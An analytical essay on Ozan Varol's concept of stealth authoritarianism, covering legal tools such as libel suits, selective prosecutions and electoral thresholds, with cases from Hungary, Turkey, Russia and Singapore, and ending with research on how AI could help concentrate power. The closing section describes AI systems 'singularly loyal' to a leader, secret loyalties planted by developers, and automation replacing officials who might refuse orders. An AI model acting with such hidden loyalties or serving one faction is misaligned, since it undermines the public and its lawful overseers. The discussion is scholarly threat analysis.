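# Ozan Varol's stealth authoritarianism and gradual AI-enabled power concentration

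## What stealth authoritarianism is and why leaders choose it

In stealth authoritarianism, a government pursues anti-democratic ends through legal mechanisms that also exist in democracies. For example, it sues a critical editor for libel or has tax inspectors investigate her, rather than jailing her without trial. Ozan Varol, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, named the practice while teaching at Lewis & Clark Law School.

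*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015), an article in the Iowa Law Review, starts from the end of the Cold War, when governments, international bodies and campaign groups were making open dictatorship harder to sustain. By 1998 the United States had democracy programmes in more than 100 countries, and international agreements had begun to penalise unconstitutional seizures of power. Many dictatorships fell. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, classed 46% of countries as "not free" in 1972 and 24% in 2012. Varol argues that many leaders still wanted to stay in office indefinitely and learned to use ordinary law to do so.

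Varol wrote before today's AI systems existed. These systems matter to his argument because the tools he describes take many cooperative officials to run, and software might do part of that work.

### Practices, and how to tell that they are anti-democratic

The "ends" in the definition are hard to identify because politicians rarely announce that they mean to rig the system. Varol therefore ties anti-democratic ends to something observable, the erosion of partisan alternation (the passing of government power between parties). Stealth practices make it harder to unseat the incumbent, the person or party now in office. If unseating the incumbent becomes hard enough, voters can change their minds and still not get a change of government.

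Varol concedes that this indicator is imperfect, since a party may win for decades because people like it. Turnover alone is also weak evidence of democracy. Iran's presidency changed hands unpredictably in 1997 and 2005, but the country was authoritarian throughout. So he looks for several electoral cycles without turnover, combined with widespread stealth practices. His example is the American South, which was a one-party monopoly for much of the 20th century, largely because of manipulated electoral laws.

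Varol says he is describing practices, not a new type of regime. The usual labels (democratic, authoritarian, or something in between) can hide stealth practices in countries classed as democracies, and several of his examples come from the United States. He is not very worried about occasional use in an established democracy, because opposition parties, courts and journalists will probably catch it. Extensive use does concern him, but he does not specify a threshold, which he says depends heavily on context.

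Observers can see whether power alternates only over years, so they can't use alternation to judge a single prosecution or new registration rule at the time. Varol's concept helps them identify what harm to look for, but it is much less useful for judging whether any one lawful-looking act will contribute to that harm.

### Where stealth stops

Varol contrasts stealth authoritarianism with transparently authoritarian practices, such as violence against dissidents, closing newspapers, vote fraud, martial law, and ignoring term limits. He also counts packing the courts with loyalists and amending or replacing a constitution to remove checks on power as transparent practices, which may surprise a reader because a government can do both legally.

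Varol calls a practice transparent, even if it is legal, when it is plainly contrary to modern democratic norms. Rewriting a constitution to abolish a check on the executive is transparent because anyone can read the new text. A tax prosecution, however, looks the same whether or not its purpose is to enforce tax law. Stealth practices therefore rely mostly on sub-constitutional law, meaning ordinary statutes and regulations. Varol admits that the line between transparent and stealth practices is blurry, and one of his own cases is hard to classify. In 2010, Turkey packed its Constitutional Court through constitutional amendments, which the government presented as "democratization", citing Germany as a model.

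Several related concepts cover ground that Varol's does not. David Landau, another law professor, coined "abusive constitutionalism" in 2013 for the use of constitutional change to make a state significantly less democratic. The term covers the amendments and replacement constitutions that Varol mostly sets aside. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* describes elected leaders who treat their mandate as a licence to dismantle constitutional checks by legal means. It covers a leader's whole programme, including both constitutional and ordinary law. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) classifies how democracies decline, separating sudden collapse from a slow decay of elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Huq and Ginsburg assess the health of a whole political system. Varol's concept is the narrowest of the four and the easiest to apply to a single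 lawsuit or regulation.

### The calculation behind it

Varol uses rational-choice theory to explain why leaders choose stealth. He assumes that officeholders want to keep power and weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each way of keeping it, including how others will react. He grants that this is a reductive picture of politicians.

Open repression has the advantage of speed. Shutting down a civil society group takes less effort than subjecting it to repeated inspections, and jailing a journalist silences them sooner than a long libel case. But other states may later impose sanctions or expel the country from international organisations. At home, visible brutality can split the government's supporters and win sympathy for its opponents. Varol points to the uprisings in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, and Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, and to armies that have removed authoritarian governments.

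Legal tools take more time and work than open repression, but they provoke less resistance later, partly because they leave room for doubt about the government's motives. If a dissident really did evade tax, the conviction is legally sound, and a critic has to argue about why the prosecutor picked this evader. Some citizens will never notice the pattern, and others will notice but object less than they would to a beating. Because the opposition keeps some room to speak and stand for office, people also feel that they are taking part in politics. All of this makes it harder to gather a crowd large enough to threaten the government.

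Foreign critics also risk embarrassment when their own countries have similar laws. German politicians who attack Turkey's high electoral threshold invite questions about Germany's own. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, routinely answered critics with such comparisons, saying of a much-criticised media law that every passage in it had a counterpart elsewhere in the European Union. International bodies are also slow to condemn the abuse of laws they recommended.

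Stealth authoritarianism depends on officials having discretion, the freedom to choose whether, when and against whom to act. Discretion makes selective enforcement possible. In a country where tax evasion is common, prosecutors can charge the government's critics and leave everyone else alone, and each case will stand up in court. Vague laws give officials more discretion, and they frighten people before anyone is charged because nobody can be sure what is forbidden. Varol cites complaints that laws in Russia, Turkey, Hungary, Algeria, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia are vague.

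Judges and prosecutors need discretion to fit the law to individual cases, so democracies cannot abolish it. They try to limit it with sentencing guidelines, judicial review, a free press and opponents who benefit from exposing abuse. Even so, American defendants who claim selective prosecution very rarely win.

The other condition is that the leader controls the people who exercise the discretion. Varol relies here on the principal–agent problem, in which people who act for someone else (agents) fail to serve that person's (the principal's) interests. Voters are the principals of politicians, and stealth practices worsen the problem between them by taking away the public's means of watching and punishing the government. But a leader is also a principal, whose agents include police officers, prosecutors and clerks. A prosecutor might charge the leader's friends or refuse to charge a dissident,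 so the leader needs ways to reward and punish subordinates, by promoting, reassigning or firing them. Courts can help by reporting on what officials are doing.

By this reasoning, hybrid regimes, which hold real but unfair elections, are the most likely to use stealth authoritarianism. They need some popular support and foreign approval, so open repression is very damaging to them, and their officials face weaker restraints than officials in a democracy. Dependence on foreign investment is another reason to use it, since investors like the appearance of the rule of law. Monarchies that rest on religion or lineage and juntas that rest on their armies have less to gain. Their reputations may be beyond repair anyway, and being known as tough can be useful to them.

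Varol expects the shift from open to stealth methods to be incomplete. Governments return to open methods when stealth methods fail, and some never learn to use stealth methods at all.

### The trouble with checklists

Varol therefore criticises the checklists that donors and international organisations tend to use to judge countries, which cover periodic elections, separation of powers and a set of guaranteed rights. A government can satisfy every item and still put its opponents at an unfair disadvantage. Azerbaijan, Russia, Venezuela and Yemen all belonged to the Community of Democracies, an intergovernmental coalition with exactly this kind of membership criteria. Academic indices had the same weakness. On the widely used Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10, Hungary scored 10 and Turkey 9 in the data Varol used, which ran to 2013. By then Orbán's party, Fidesz, had replaced Hungary's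 constitution and forced out much of the senior judiciary.

The Hungarian score is an embarrassing error, and an odd example for Varol's argument. The index also failed to reflect Hungary's replacement of its constitution to remove checks, which Varol classifies as a transparent practice, the kind he thinks checklists detect fairly well.

Varol also argues that the checklists helped to cause the problem. In his account, they penalized the practices they could detect, so leaders switched to others that escaped detection, and a passing grade then helped hide what those leaders were doing. The incentive he describes is real, but his evidence that it drove the change is mainly timing. The number of "not free" countries would also have fallen if many of them had simply become freer.

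### Does it last?

Varol argues that stealth may make authoritarian rule more durable, because it placates audiences at home and abroad and disables opponents without making martyrs of them. Even an election defeat may change little, because the winners inherit a system that favours whoever holds office. Varol cites findings by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way that many successor parties after the Cold War did not govern democratically either. Leaders also copy one another's methods.

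However, Varol calls stealth a lesser moral evil in many cases, since a libel suit is better than torture and a prosecution with a right of appeal is better than imprisonment without trial. He adds that institutions set up for show may start to work once other people run them. White segregationists in the American South turned to race-neutral laws when the consequences of open discrimination became too severe, and the historian Christopher Schmidt, whom Varol cites, sees that as a sign that the system was in retreat.

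A theory that allows a regime to persist, harden or democratise is difficult to refute with one country, but Hungary is still an example of how such a regime can end. In April 2026, Orbán lost an election after 16 years in government and conceded quickly. According to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), Tisza, the party of the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats. Turnout was a record 79.56%.

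Hungary's election was not a fair contest. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's observers, found real political choice alongside misuse of public resources, heavily skewed media and weak oversight of campaign money. But the seat rules Orbán had made worked against him. More than half the seats go to whoever comes first in a local district, and a compensation mechanism then favours the largest party. According to *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026), rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters while some urban ones had 90,000, so a party that swept the countryside could turn a modest lead into a two-thirds majority. Orbán had done that repeatedly, and Magyar did the same to him after spending most of two years touring villages.

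This shows a weakness that Varol underrates when he explains why stealth authoritarianism lasts. To keep up the appearance of democracy, a leader has to hold elections that an opponent can in principle win, and rules neutral enough to pass as democratic will sometimes help the opposition. Orbán had assumed that his opponents would stay divided.

*How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen, 2026) argues that the European Union's suspension of funds from the end of 2022 also weakened the government, by slowing the economy and beginning to unravel the patronage network that sustained it. Varol had described the Union as powerless to stop Fidesz. Kelemen attributes the Union's long delay to party politics, since Fidesz belonged to Europe's main centre-right alliance until 2021 and Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, shielded it. If he is right, Fidesz's disguise fooled Brussels less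 than Varol's theory would suggest, because European leaders could see what was happening and had reasons not to act.

Much of what Orbán built over sixteen years survived his loss of office. Scheppele (2026) notes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that only five of the fifteen Constitutional Court judges, all chosen under Fidesz, have terms that end within four years. A council of Orbán-era appointees can also block the budget, which may bring down parliament. She also cites a finding that over the last thirty years, 90% of democracies that recovered from autocratic capture slid into another autocratic episode within five years.

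Magyar's government has used its two-thirds majority to respond. In June it set an eight-year lifetime limit on prime ministers, which bars Orbán from returning because it counts past service, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW. In July parliament voted 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting, for an amendment aimed at removing President Tamás Sulyok (Spike, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). Sulyok said he had no choice but to approve the legislation and stepped down, although Scheppele had expected him to resist (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

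Before the vote, Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary* (2026) that the plan lacked due process and gave the public five days to comment. It compared a new retirement age for Constitutional Court judges, which would remove the court's president, with the one Fidesz had used in 2011 to force out senior judges. Scheppele answers this sort of objection by arguing that strict legality now may protect the people who broke the system. Both arguments have merit. In Varol's terms, the new government's methods are not stealthy, since it is changing the constitution openly. Their effect on alternation in power, good or bad, depends on whether Fidesz can still win without Orbán as its candidate for prime minister.

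The outside pressure that, in Varol's account, made it worthwhile to hide repression has also weakened since 2015. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, long a main channel for American democracy assistance, and cancelled most of its programmes. Days before the Hungarian vote, Vice President JD Vance came to Budapest to support Orbán, a visit that Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) calls a political own goal. Varol's model implies, though he did not draw this inference himself, that when a major power stops punishing open repression, leaders have less reason to take the slow legal route and some should return to open repression. This should apply most to governments that cared mainly about Washington's reaction. Orbán's government depended on money from Brussels, and all such governments still have their own populations to fear.

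## Recognising the legal tools and how each one works

Varol sorts the tools of stealth authoritarianism into six groups: libel suits, prosecutions for non-political crimes, electoral laws, surveillance, judicial review, and a mixed group of tolerated dissent and democratic reforms. He does not claim the list is complete. Every tool has a purpose that a committed democrat would accept, so an observer has to look at how officials use it and how that affects the opposition's chances of winning office.

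### Libel suits

Libel law lets people recover damages from someone whose published words have injured their reputation. When officeholders use it against critics, criticism becomes expensive even for those who win, since a newspaper may have to pay lawyers for years. Editors who see this happen drop similar stories, and voters go into the next election knowing less about the officeholders they are judging.

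Banning a text outright can draw attention to it. In 2011, the Turkish government seized *The Imam's Army*, a book about Islamist infiltration of the police, before it was published. Someone posted the text online, and more than 100,000 readers downloaded it in a day.

In Singapore, a libel award can also end a politician's career if they cannot pay it, because electoral rules bar undischarged bankrupts (people whom a court has not yet released from their debts) from public office. Between 1971 and 1993, 11 opposition leaders declared bankruptcy after lawsuits against them. Varol takes that count from the legal scholar Li-ann Thio, and it does not show how many of the suits had merit. Among foreign publishers, Dow Jones and the International Herald Tribune apologised for articles, and The Economist lost libel judgments in 1993, 2004 and 2005.

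Each of Singapore's rules is fairly ordinary. Other countries also bar bankrupts from office, and Australia's High Court, like Singapore's courts, declines to give politicians' critics the strong protection they have in the United States. The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet found only one of Singapore's limits on expression that might be unusual, a rule that allows higher damages when the target is a public official. The harm comes from the rules' combined effect, so an observer should find out whether losing a case has consequences beyond the damages, and whether the damages bear any relation to the injury.

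Officials in the American South used the same tool during the civil rights era, even though the United States was an established democracy. By 1964, they had filed libel claims worth $388 million against news organisations and civil rights leaders. Lester Sullivan, a police commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the New York Times over an advertisement that accused the police of brutality against activists. His suit and its companion cases sought $5.6 million, enough to threaten the paper's solvency.

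In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a public official suing for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The ruling made such suits much harder to win, but officials can still file them, and a defendant without a large legal budget may prefer to apologise rather than fight the case.

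### Prosecutions for non-political crimes

States have to prosecute tax evasion, fraud and embezzlement, even when the suspect is rich or has political ambitions. These prosecutions can also remove a political challenger or cut off a challenger's funding, and in many of these cases there is good evidence of guilt.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Russian oil executive, had funded opposition parties and media critical of the Kremlin. In April 2003, he confirmed that he would leave business and join opposition politics. Within months, prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and fraud, and he received eight years in prison. A second conviction in December 2010, for stealing 218 million tons of oil and laundering $27 billion, added six years.

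Khodorkovsky took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which then had jurisdiction over Russia. The judges found that the conditions and process of his detention violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but that there was insufficient evidence of a political motive for the prosecutions. Insufficient evidence does not establish that the motive was innocent, but this distinction is easily lost in public argument, and a government can present such a judgment as an exoneration. Khodorkovsky served ten years before President Vladimir Putin freed him in December 2013, shortly before Russia hosted the Winter Olympics.

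A government can also use taxes against a newspaper's owners. Most Turkish media companies belong to larger corporations, so the government can reward a loyal newspaper with state contracts for its parent company and punish a critical one with a tax bill. In 2009, the authorities fined the Dogan Media Group, the country's largest media company, $2.5 billion. A few months earlier, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister and now president, had asked the public to boycott Dogan's newspapers. The fine later fell to about $600 million, but Dogan still had to sell two of the country's largest newspapers and its own main television station.

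An audit can harm a company before it finds any wrongdoing. During the protests of summer 2013, a hotel owned by the Koç Group, Turkey's largest company, sheltered people from tear gas. Erdoğan accused the company of abetting unlawful acts, and a few weeks later finance ministry officials raided three of its energy businesses. The ministry called the audits routine, but investors disagreed, and Koç lost an estimated $930 million in market value in a day.

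In all three cases, the legal action closely followed a political act, which is the easiest sign for an outsider to see. The settlement matters too, because if a tax dispute ends with a critical newspaper changing hands, the government was probably not just trying to recover unpaid tax.

### Electoral laws

Politicians write the rules they compete under. Many of these rules are necessary, since fraud can keep a government in office and a parliament of tiny parties may be unable to form a government. Varol's main example is Turkey's electoral threshold, the share of the national vote that a party needs before it receives any seats. Turkey set it at 10%, twice Germany's 5%, in the early 1980s after two decades of weak coalitions.

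In November 2002, only two of 18 parties cleared the threshold. The official results appear in OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey Parliamentary Elections 3 November 2002* (2002), a report by Europe's main election-observation office:

| | Share of votes | Seats (of 550) | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and Development Party (AKP) | 34.3% | 363 | 66% |
| Republican People's Party (CHP) | 19.4% | 178 | 32% |
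| Independents | – | 9 | 2% |

About 45% of voters had chosen parties that won no seats. Varol says the AKP, Erdoğan's party, won 64% of the seats, but it won 66%. His figure matches the AKP's share of the votes cast for the two parties that won seats (34.3% out of 53.7%). Its share of seats was a little higher because Turkey allocates them by district, which favours large parties.

However, the 2002 election is an awkward example for Varol, because the threshold removed the incumbents from parliament. All three governing parties fell below 10%, with the prime minister's party on 1.2%, and neither of the winning parties had sat in the previous parliament. The AKP won despite other legal tools used against it. A 1998 conviction for reciting a poem at a rally barred Erdoğan from standing, and the chief prosecutor was trying to have the party dissolved. A high threshold helps parties that are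 already large. The AKP was one of them once it was in government, and Erdoğan defended the rule as a source of stability.

Observers can check that defence against what happened. Five parties entered parliament in 1999, but splits had increased the number to 11 by 2002, and that year's election was Turkey's fourth early election in a row. OSCE/ODIHR advised the government to consider lowering the threshold. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless accepted the 10% rule in 2008, reasoning that states have wide latitude in designing elections.

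Turkey cut its electoral threshold to 7% in 2022. The Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on the Amendments to the Electoral Legislation* (2022) welcomed the cut but noted that 7% was still among the highest thresholds in Europe. The same law changed how seats are allocated in a way that disfavours smaller parties, and had judges for local electoral boards chosen by lottery instead of seniority. The AKP and its ally, the Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), took the law through parliament in a few weeks, with little involvement from the opposition and none from civil society. People consulted in Ankara for the opinion also described a pattern of rewriting the rules before each round of elections.

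Haste, exclusion and repeated revision are therefore worth watching for, even when the main change is an improvement. These signs may soon matter again in Turkey. In August 2026, the MHP's leader called for a new electoral system "based on political stability", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Bahçeli calls for overhaul of party, election systems*. In November, soL Haber's *AKP ve MHP’nin seçim düzenlemesi hazırlığının arkasında ne var?* (2026) described talk that the AKP and MHP were preparing amendments.

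Some of these rules can be recognised by counting who qualifies under them. In 2005, Egypt opened its presidential election to rival candidates, but only from parties that had existed for five years and held at least 5% of the seats in each chamber of parliament. Only President Hosni Mubarak's party qualified. A waiver let other parties compete in the first election, and the American secretary of state praised the new system as a step towards democracy.

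Varol also places campaign finance rules in this group, including a 2012 Russian law that makes non-governmental groups register as "foreign agents" if they take foreign money and engage in political activity. American law also bars foreign money from elections, but Russian officials used their law to audit human rights and anti-corruption groups such as Memorial and Transparency International.

### Surveillance

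Governments need to trace terrorists' money and criminals' communications, and since the attacks of September 2001 the UN Security Council has required them to adopt some surveillance measures. An incumbent can use the same powers against opponents. People who think the state is watching them become more careful about what they say. Officials can reveal an embarrassing secret or threaten to reveal it. They can also pass what they find to prosecutors, who then bring a tax or fraud case like those above.

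The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental group that sets standards against money laundering, blacklisted Russia and asked it to create a financial intelligence unit. Russia built a financial monitoring service, staffed it with veterans of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and placed it under Putin's formal control. The FATF then admitted Russia as a full member, called the unit "exemplary" and in 2011 listed it among the best in the world. In July 2013, Russia took over the FATF's presidency.

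Varol, following the Russia specialists Clifford Gaddy and William Partlett, says that Putin used the service from the beginning to collect material on his opponents. Its head said, "Our job is to know everything about everybody," and added that people therefore did not go too far. This is good evidence of an intention to intimidate but weaker evidence of actual blackmail, and Varol does not name a prosecution that began with the service's files.

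Under the FATF's own standard, such units should be operationally independent. Anyone could have checked this in Russia's case by asking who appointed the unit's head and who received its reports. The FATF mostly praised the unit's ability to trace money, but an agency can be very good at that and still work for one politician.

### Courts, tolerated dissent and reform

Judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws and official acts, can strengthen a government as well as restrain it. Putin authorised federal courts to annul regional laws that conflicted with the constitution, much as American courts can. They struck down thousands, which weakened the regional governments that might have checked him. Courts that sometimes rule against the government also make it look restrained. Under Mubarak, Egyptian judges found fraud in hundreds of elections and the government complied with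 their rulings, but the courts largely refused to hear challenges to the emergency laws and military trials of civilians that he relied on to keep control. An observer should therefore look at which kinds of case the government never loses, as well as how often it loses.

Opposition parties, independent newspapers and legal reforms are normal parts of democracy, and Varol accepts that a government may offer them sincerely. They can also let critics vent and help the government answer foreign complaints. Azerbaijan under President Heydar Aliyev allowed many kinds of civil society groups, but registration and reporting rules in such countries can keep those groups weak. Turkey abolished its feared Special Security Courts while Erdoğan was prime minister, but other courts ended up with the same sweeping powers. When a government abolishes an institution like this, it is worth checking whether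 another one has taken over its powers.

### A case from 2025 and 2026

Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, is widely thought to be the politician most capable of beating Erdoğan in an election. Police arrested him on 19 March 2025. Within days, a court ordered his detention on the same day that members of the CHP, then the main opposition party, chose him as their presidential candidate (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Prosecutors later filed an indictment of almost 4,000 pages, and the trial of İmamoğlu and 406 others opened in March 2026.

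The prosecutors accuse İmamoğlu of running a criminal organisation that profited from bribes and rigged tenders. The government says that Turkey's courts are independent and denies influencing them. Human Rights Watch calls the prosecution politically motivated, and supports this with a timeline of official moves against İmamoğlu and his party. The Star's *Turkey opposition leader says Imamoglu trial is purely political* (2026) reports that Akın Gürlek, who led the investigation, became justice minister the month before the trial began. His promotion doesn't show whether the mayor took bribes, but it makes the government's claim that the courts are independent harder to believe.

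İmamoğlu denies all the charges. He began his defence in October 2026, with prosecutors seeking between 828 and 2,352 years in prison, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*. The court has not yet ruled on the charges. It heard witnesses and plaintiffs in November, according to Medyascope's *Corruption trial targeting imprisoned Istanbul Mayor resumes* (2026).

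He is also on trial for espionage and for forging his university diploma, which the authorities have revoked. Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu faces 3 hearings on same day* (2026) covers all three cases. The diploma matters because Turkey's constitution requires a president to have completed higher education. As with Singapore's bankruptcy rule, a decision on a separate matter can keep a politician out of office, and an acquittal on the corruption charges would not by itself make İmamoğlu eligible again.

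In Bursa, Turkey's fourth-largest city, the AKP won control after a court jailed the opposition mayor on corruption charges, according to Arab News' *Turkiye’s opposition under pressure as Istanbul mayor trial drags on*. The opposition lost the office without losing an election, although if the mayor was guilty of corruption, losing office was the right outcome.

The European Court of Human Rights has given priority to İmamoğlu's complaint about his detention, according to the Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *The trial against Ekrem İmamoğlu questions the future of democracy*. As Khodorkovsky's case showed, İmamoğlu could win that complaint without proving that his detention was politically motivated.

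### The honest uses of the same tools

The main objection to this catalogue is that it describes much of ordinary government. Seventeen American states had criminal libel laws in 2005, as did Canada and Italy. Germany and Canada ask voters for identification. Judging governments by these tools alone would label all of them authoritarian. It would also protect corrupt politicians, since anyone facing a fraud charge could join the opposition and call the case political.

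The warning signs can mislead too. When charges follow a candidacy announcement, the timing may be innocent, because a politician who expects to be charged has a good reason to announce first. A very large tax fine may reflect very large tax evasion. A hurried electoral law may contain a reform that outside experts have wanted for years, as Turkey's did in 2022.

Varol acknowledges that these tools have honest uses, but his method makes it hard to say how common those uses are. He chose prominent examples of abuse and did not count the libel suits, audits and prosecutions that had nothing to do with politics. His cases show that governments can use each tool against their opponents, but not how likely it is that a particular tax audit is an abuse. That depends on how the same officials treat taxpayers with similar accounts and no political ambitions, and his examples rarely include that comparison.

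## Working out what AI adds

Varol does not appear to have written about AI, and nobody else seems to have applied his concept to it by name. Several writers have made similar arguments independently. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, argues that AI policing pushes governments towards authoritarian rule. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a few people could use AI to escape the limits on their power. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six AI systems that governments and police already use. The idea they cite that is closest to Varol's is the "menu of manipulation", a term the political scientist Andreas Schedler uses for the ways rulers tilt law enforcement and elections in their favour while maintaining an appearance of legality.

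The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha comes closer still with what she calls "algorithmic rule by law". FEPS's *Algorithmic Rule by Law* summarises her argument that governments can use algorithms that look legal and efficient while eroding the protection that law is supposed to give. But Smuha insists that carelessness can do this as well as bad intent, whereas Varol's concept requires an anti-democratic aim. None of these writers set out to test his theory, so a reader has to combine their work with his to infer how AI changes stealth authoritarianism.

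### Finding an offence for everyone

Selective enforcement works only if the target has broken a law and the government can find out. In a tax case, inspectors have to go through the accounts, which takes time and staff, so a government can pursue only a limited number of people at once.

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks AI could do much of this work. Cameras across a city, with software to analyse the footage, might give police probable cause (the grounds American law requires for an arrest) against almost every resident, at least for minor offences such as speeding or jaywalking. An arrest allows police to search the person, their car and, to a more limited extent, their home, so a trivial offence could lead to evidence of a serious one. Police couldn't arrest everyone, and Tokson warns that officials might choose whom to arrest for political reasons.

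Police in cities such as Chicago and New York already have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of AI surveillance cameras, and hundreds of American agencies use facial recognition. Ferguson (2026) adds in *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* that police and prosecutors can search data from people's own cars, phones, watches and medical devices for incriminating clues.

Davidson and colleagues argue more broadly that governments often hold legal powers they barely use because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, including against selected opponents. A leader using the tools Varol describes could, for example, have AI check every critical newspaper's tax returns, or every campaign group's registration forms, for mistakes that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

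More detection doesn't have to mean more abuse. If a government fined everyone its cameras caught, it would not be singling anyone out, and angry voters would probably get the law changed. A complete record of offences would also include the ones that officials ignored. Defendants need those cases for comparison to prove selective enforcement, and at present they are very hard to get. But the records would help only if a court made the government hand them over, and a government that was abusing the records would have a strong reason to refuse.

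### Replacing the people who might refuse

A leader who uses the law against opponents depends on police officers, prosecutors and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Tokson argues that automation weakens this check. A largely automated police force needs far fewer people, so its commander has fewer to win over. Machines also follow orders without hesitation and don't become whistleblowers.

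His example is South Korea in 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it. She asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down.

Martial law is a transparently authoritarian practice in Varol's terms, so the episode is evidence about open repression. In a stealth case, the refusal would be much less dramatic. A tax inspector might close a file because it held no evidence of wrongdoing, or a prosecutor might decline to sign an indictment.

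Davidson and colleagues discuss both this kind of office work and soldiers. They call AI systems that serve one person or a small group "singularly loyal" and argue that a head of state could remove important checks by replacing government employees with such systems. They are especially concerned about bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

According to the report, AI will probably not be loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But a head of state has real authority and can push for obedience. Designers also have to decide what a system should do when orders, laws and ethical norms conflict, and often there is no obvious answer. In a war or a pandemic, fewer people may check those decisions. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president demands AI systems across the executive branch that put presidential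 directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the courts let the plan proceed.

Davidson and colleagues' central proposal is that AI systems should follow the law. Judging from Varol's definition, this would do little about stealth authoritarianism, since a law-abiding system would help to prepare a well-founded tax case against a critic. A human prosecutor who balks at such a case does so because he knows who the critic is and can guess why he was given the file now. An AI system may not have that context, because leaders can feed it false or misleading information about recent events, as Davidson and colleagues note. They also propose that government AI should not serve partisan interests, which fits the problem better but is harder to specify.

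Automation could also work against a leader. A system that applied one standard to every taxpayer might not carry out an order to single out critics, which a frightened clerk would have obeyed.

A leader who automates also comes to depend on new people. According to FEPS, Smuha is concerned that front-line officials lose almost all discretion while software developers make the choices involved in turning law into code. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, most likely to an executive at the company developing them. So a leader who replaced thousands of clerks with one company's software would have fewer subordinates to worry about, but a much bigger problem if the company were disloyal.

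### Power that moves while elections continue

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought and a co-author of the coups report, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she argued that people have leverage because others need their work. Today, anyone who wants to run a huge company or invade a country needs many people to cooperate. If AI could do nearly all of that work, a small group could carry out projects that most people found abhorrent, and a strike would achieve very little.

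Hadshar describes how this might look in the United States. Elections still take place, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. As a result, the candidates tend to approve of what those companies do. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete by offering better state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public believes.

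Davidson and colleagues suggest a related mechanism, based on what political scientists call the resource curse. Governments funded mainly by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might likewise have little reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

Qureshi objected that people who had fought for decades to win political power would not let it be rolled back. Hadshar agreed that the United States would probably keep the vote, but she thought it could come to matter much less. She acknowledged that AI tools might instead help large numbers of people coordinate, which would strengthen the majority. She also said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI became no more capable than it was at the time of the interview. Her argument is therefore a forecast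 about more capable systems, and the American story illustrates that forecast but isn't evidence for it.

If Hadshar is right, Varol's indicator, partisan alternation, would fail. The parties could replace each other every four years while people who never stood for election made the important decisions. An observer who counted changes of government would conclude that the democracy was healthy. Her scenario also doesn't need a leader with a plan. She expects powerful people to act strategically, but she thinks economic change and public confusion could contribute to concentrating power without anyone intending it.

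### The evidence so far

Sania and colleagues followed systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia through ten stages, from the original idea to current use. At each stage they looked for features that contributed to any of six authoritarian characteristics, such as weaker accountability or punishing people before they act. They examined most of their sources, which included leaked material, audits and investigative journalism, in July and August 2025.

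The Moscow metro's face-payment system, Sfera, is the case most like those Varol describes. The city introduced it to make paying fares easier, which any democracy might do. By 2022, the authorities had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police had arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any protest was planned. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement. The system looked harmless, but police used it for fairly open repression.

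Human review did not always work as a check. The Israeli military uses a system called Lavender to identify militants in Gaza, and says that analysts verify the targets it recommends. According to journalists' investigations cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and confirmed only that the target was male. In the United States, police have to log a reason when they search the licence-plate records of Flock Safety, a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 cities, but the reasons are often too vague to audit.

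Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam had built to detect welfare fraud. In tests, it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and it performed worse than the existing method. The city could drop it without much embarrassment because officials could cite published evidence.

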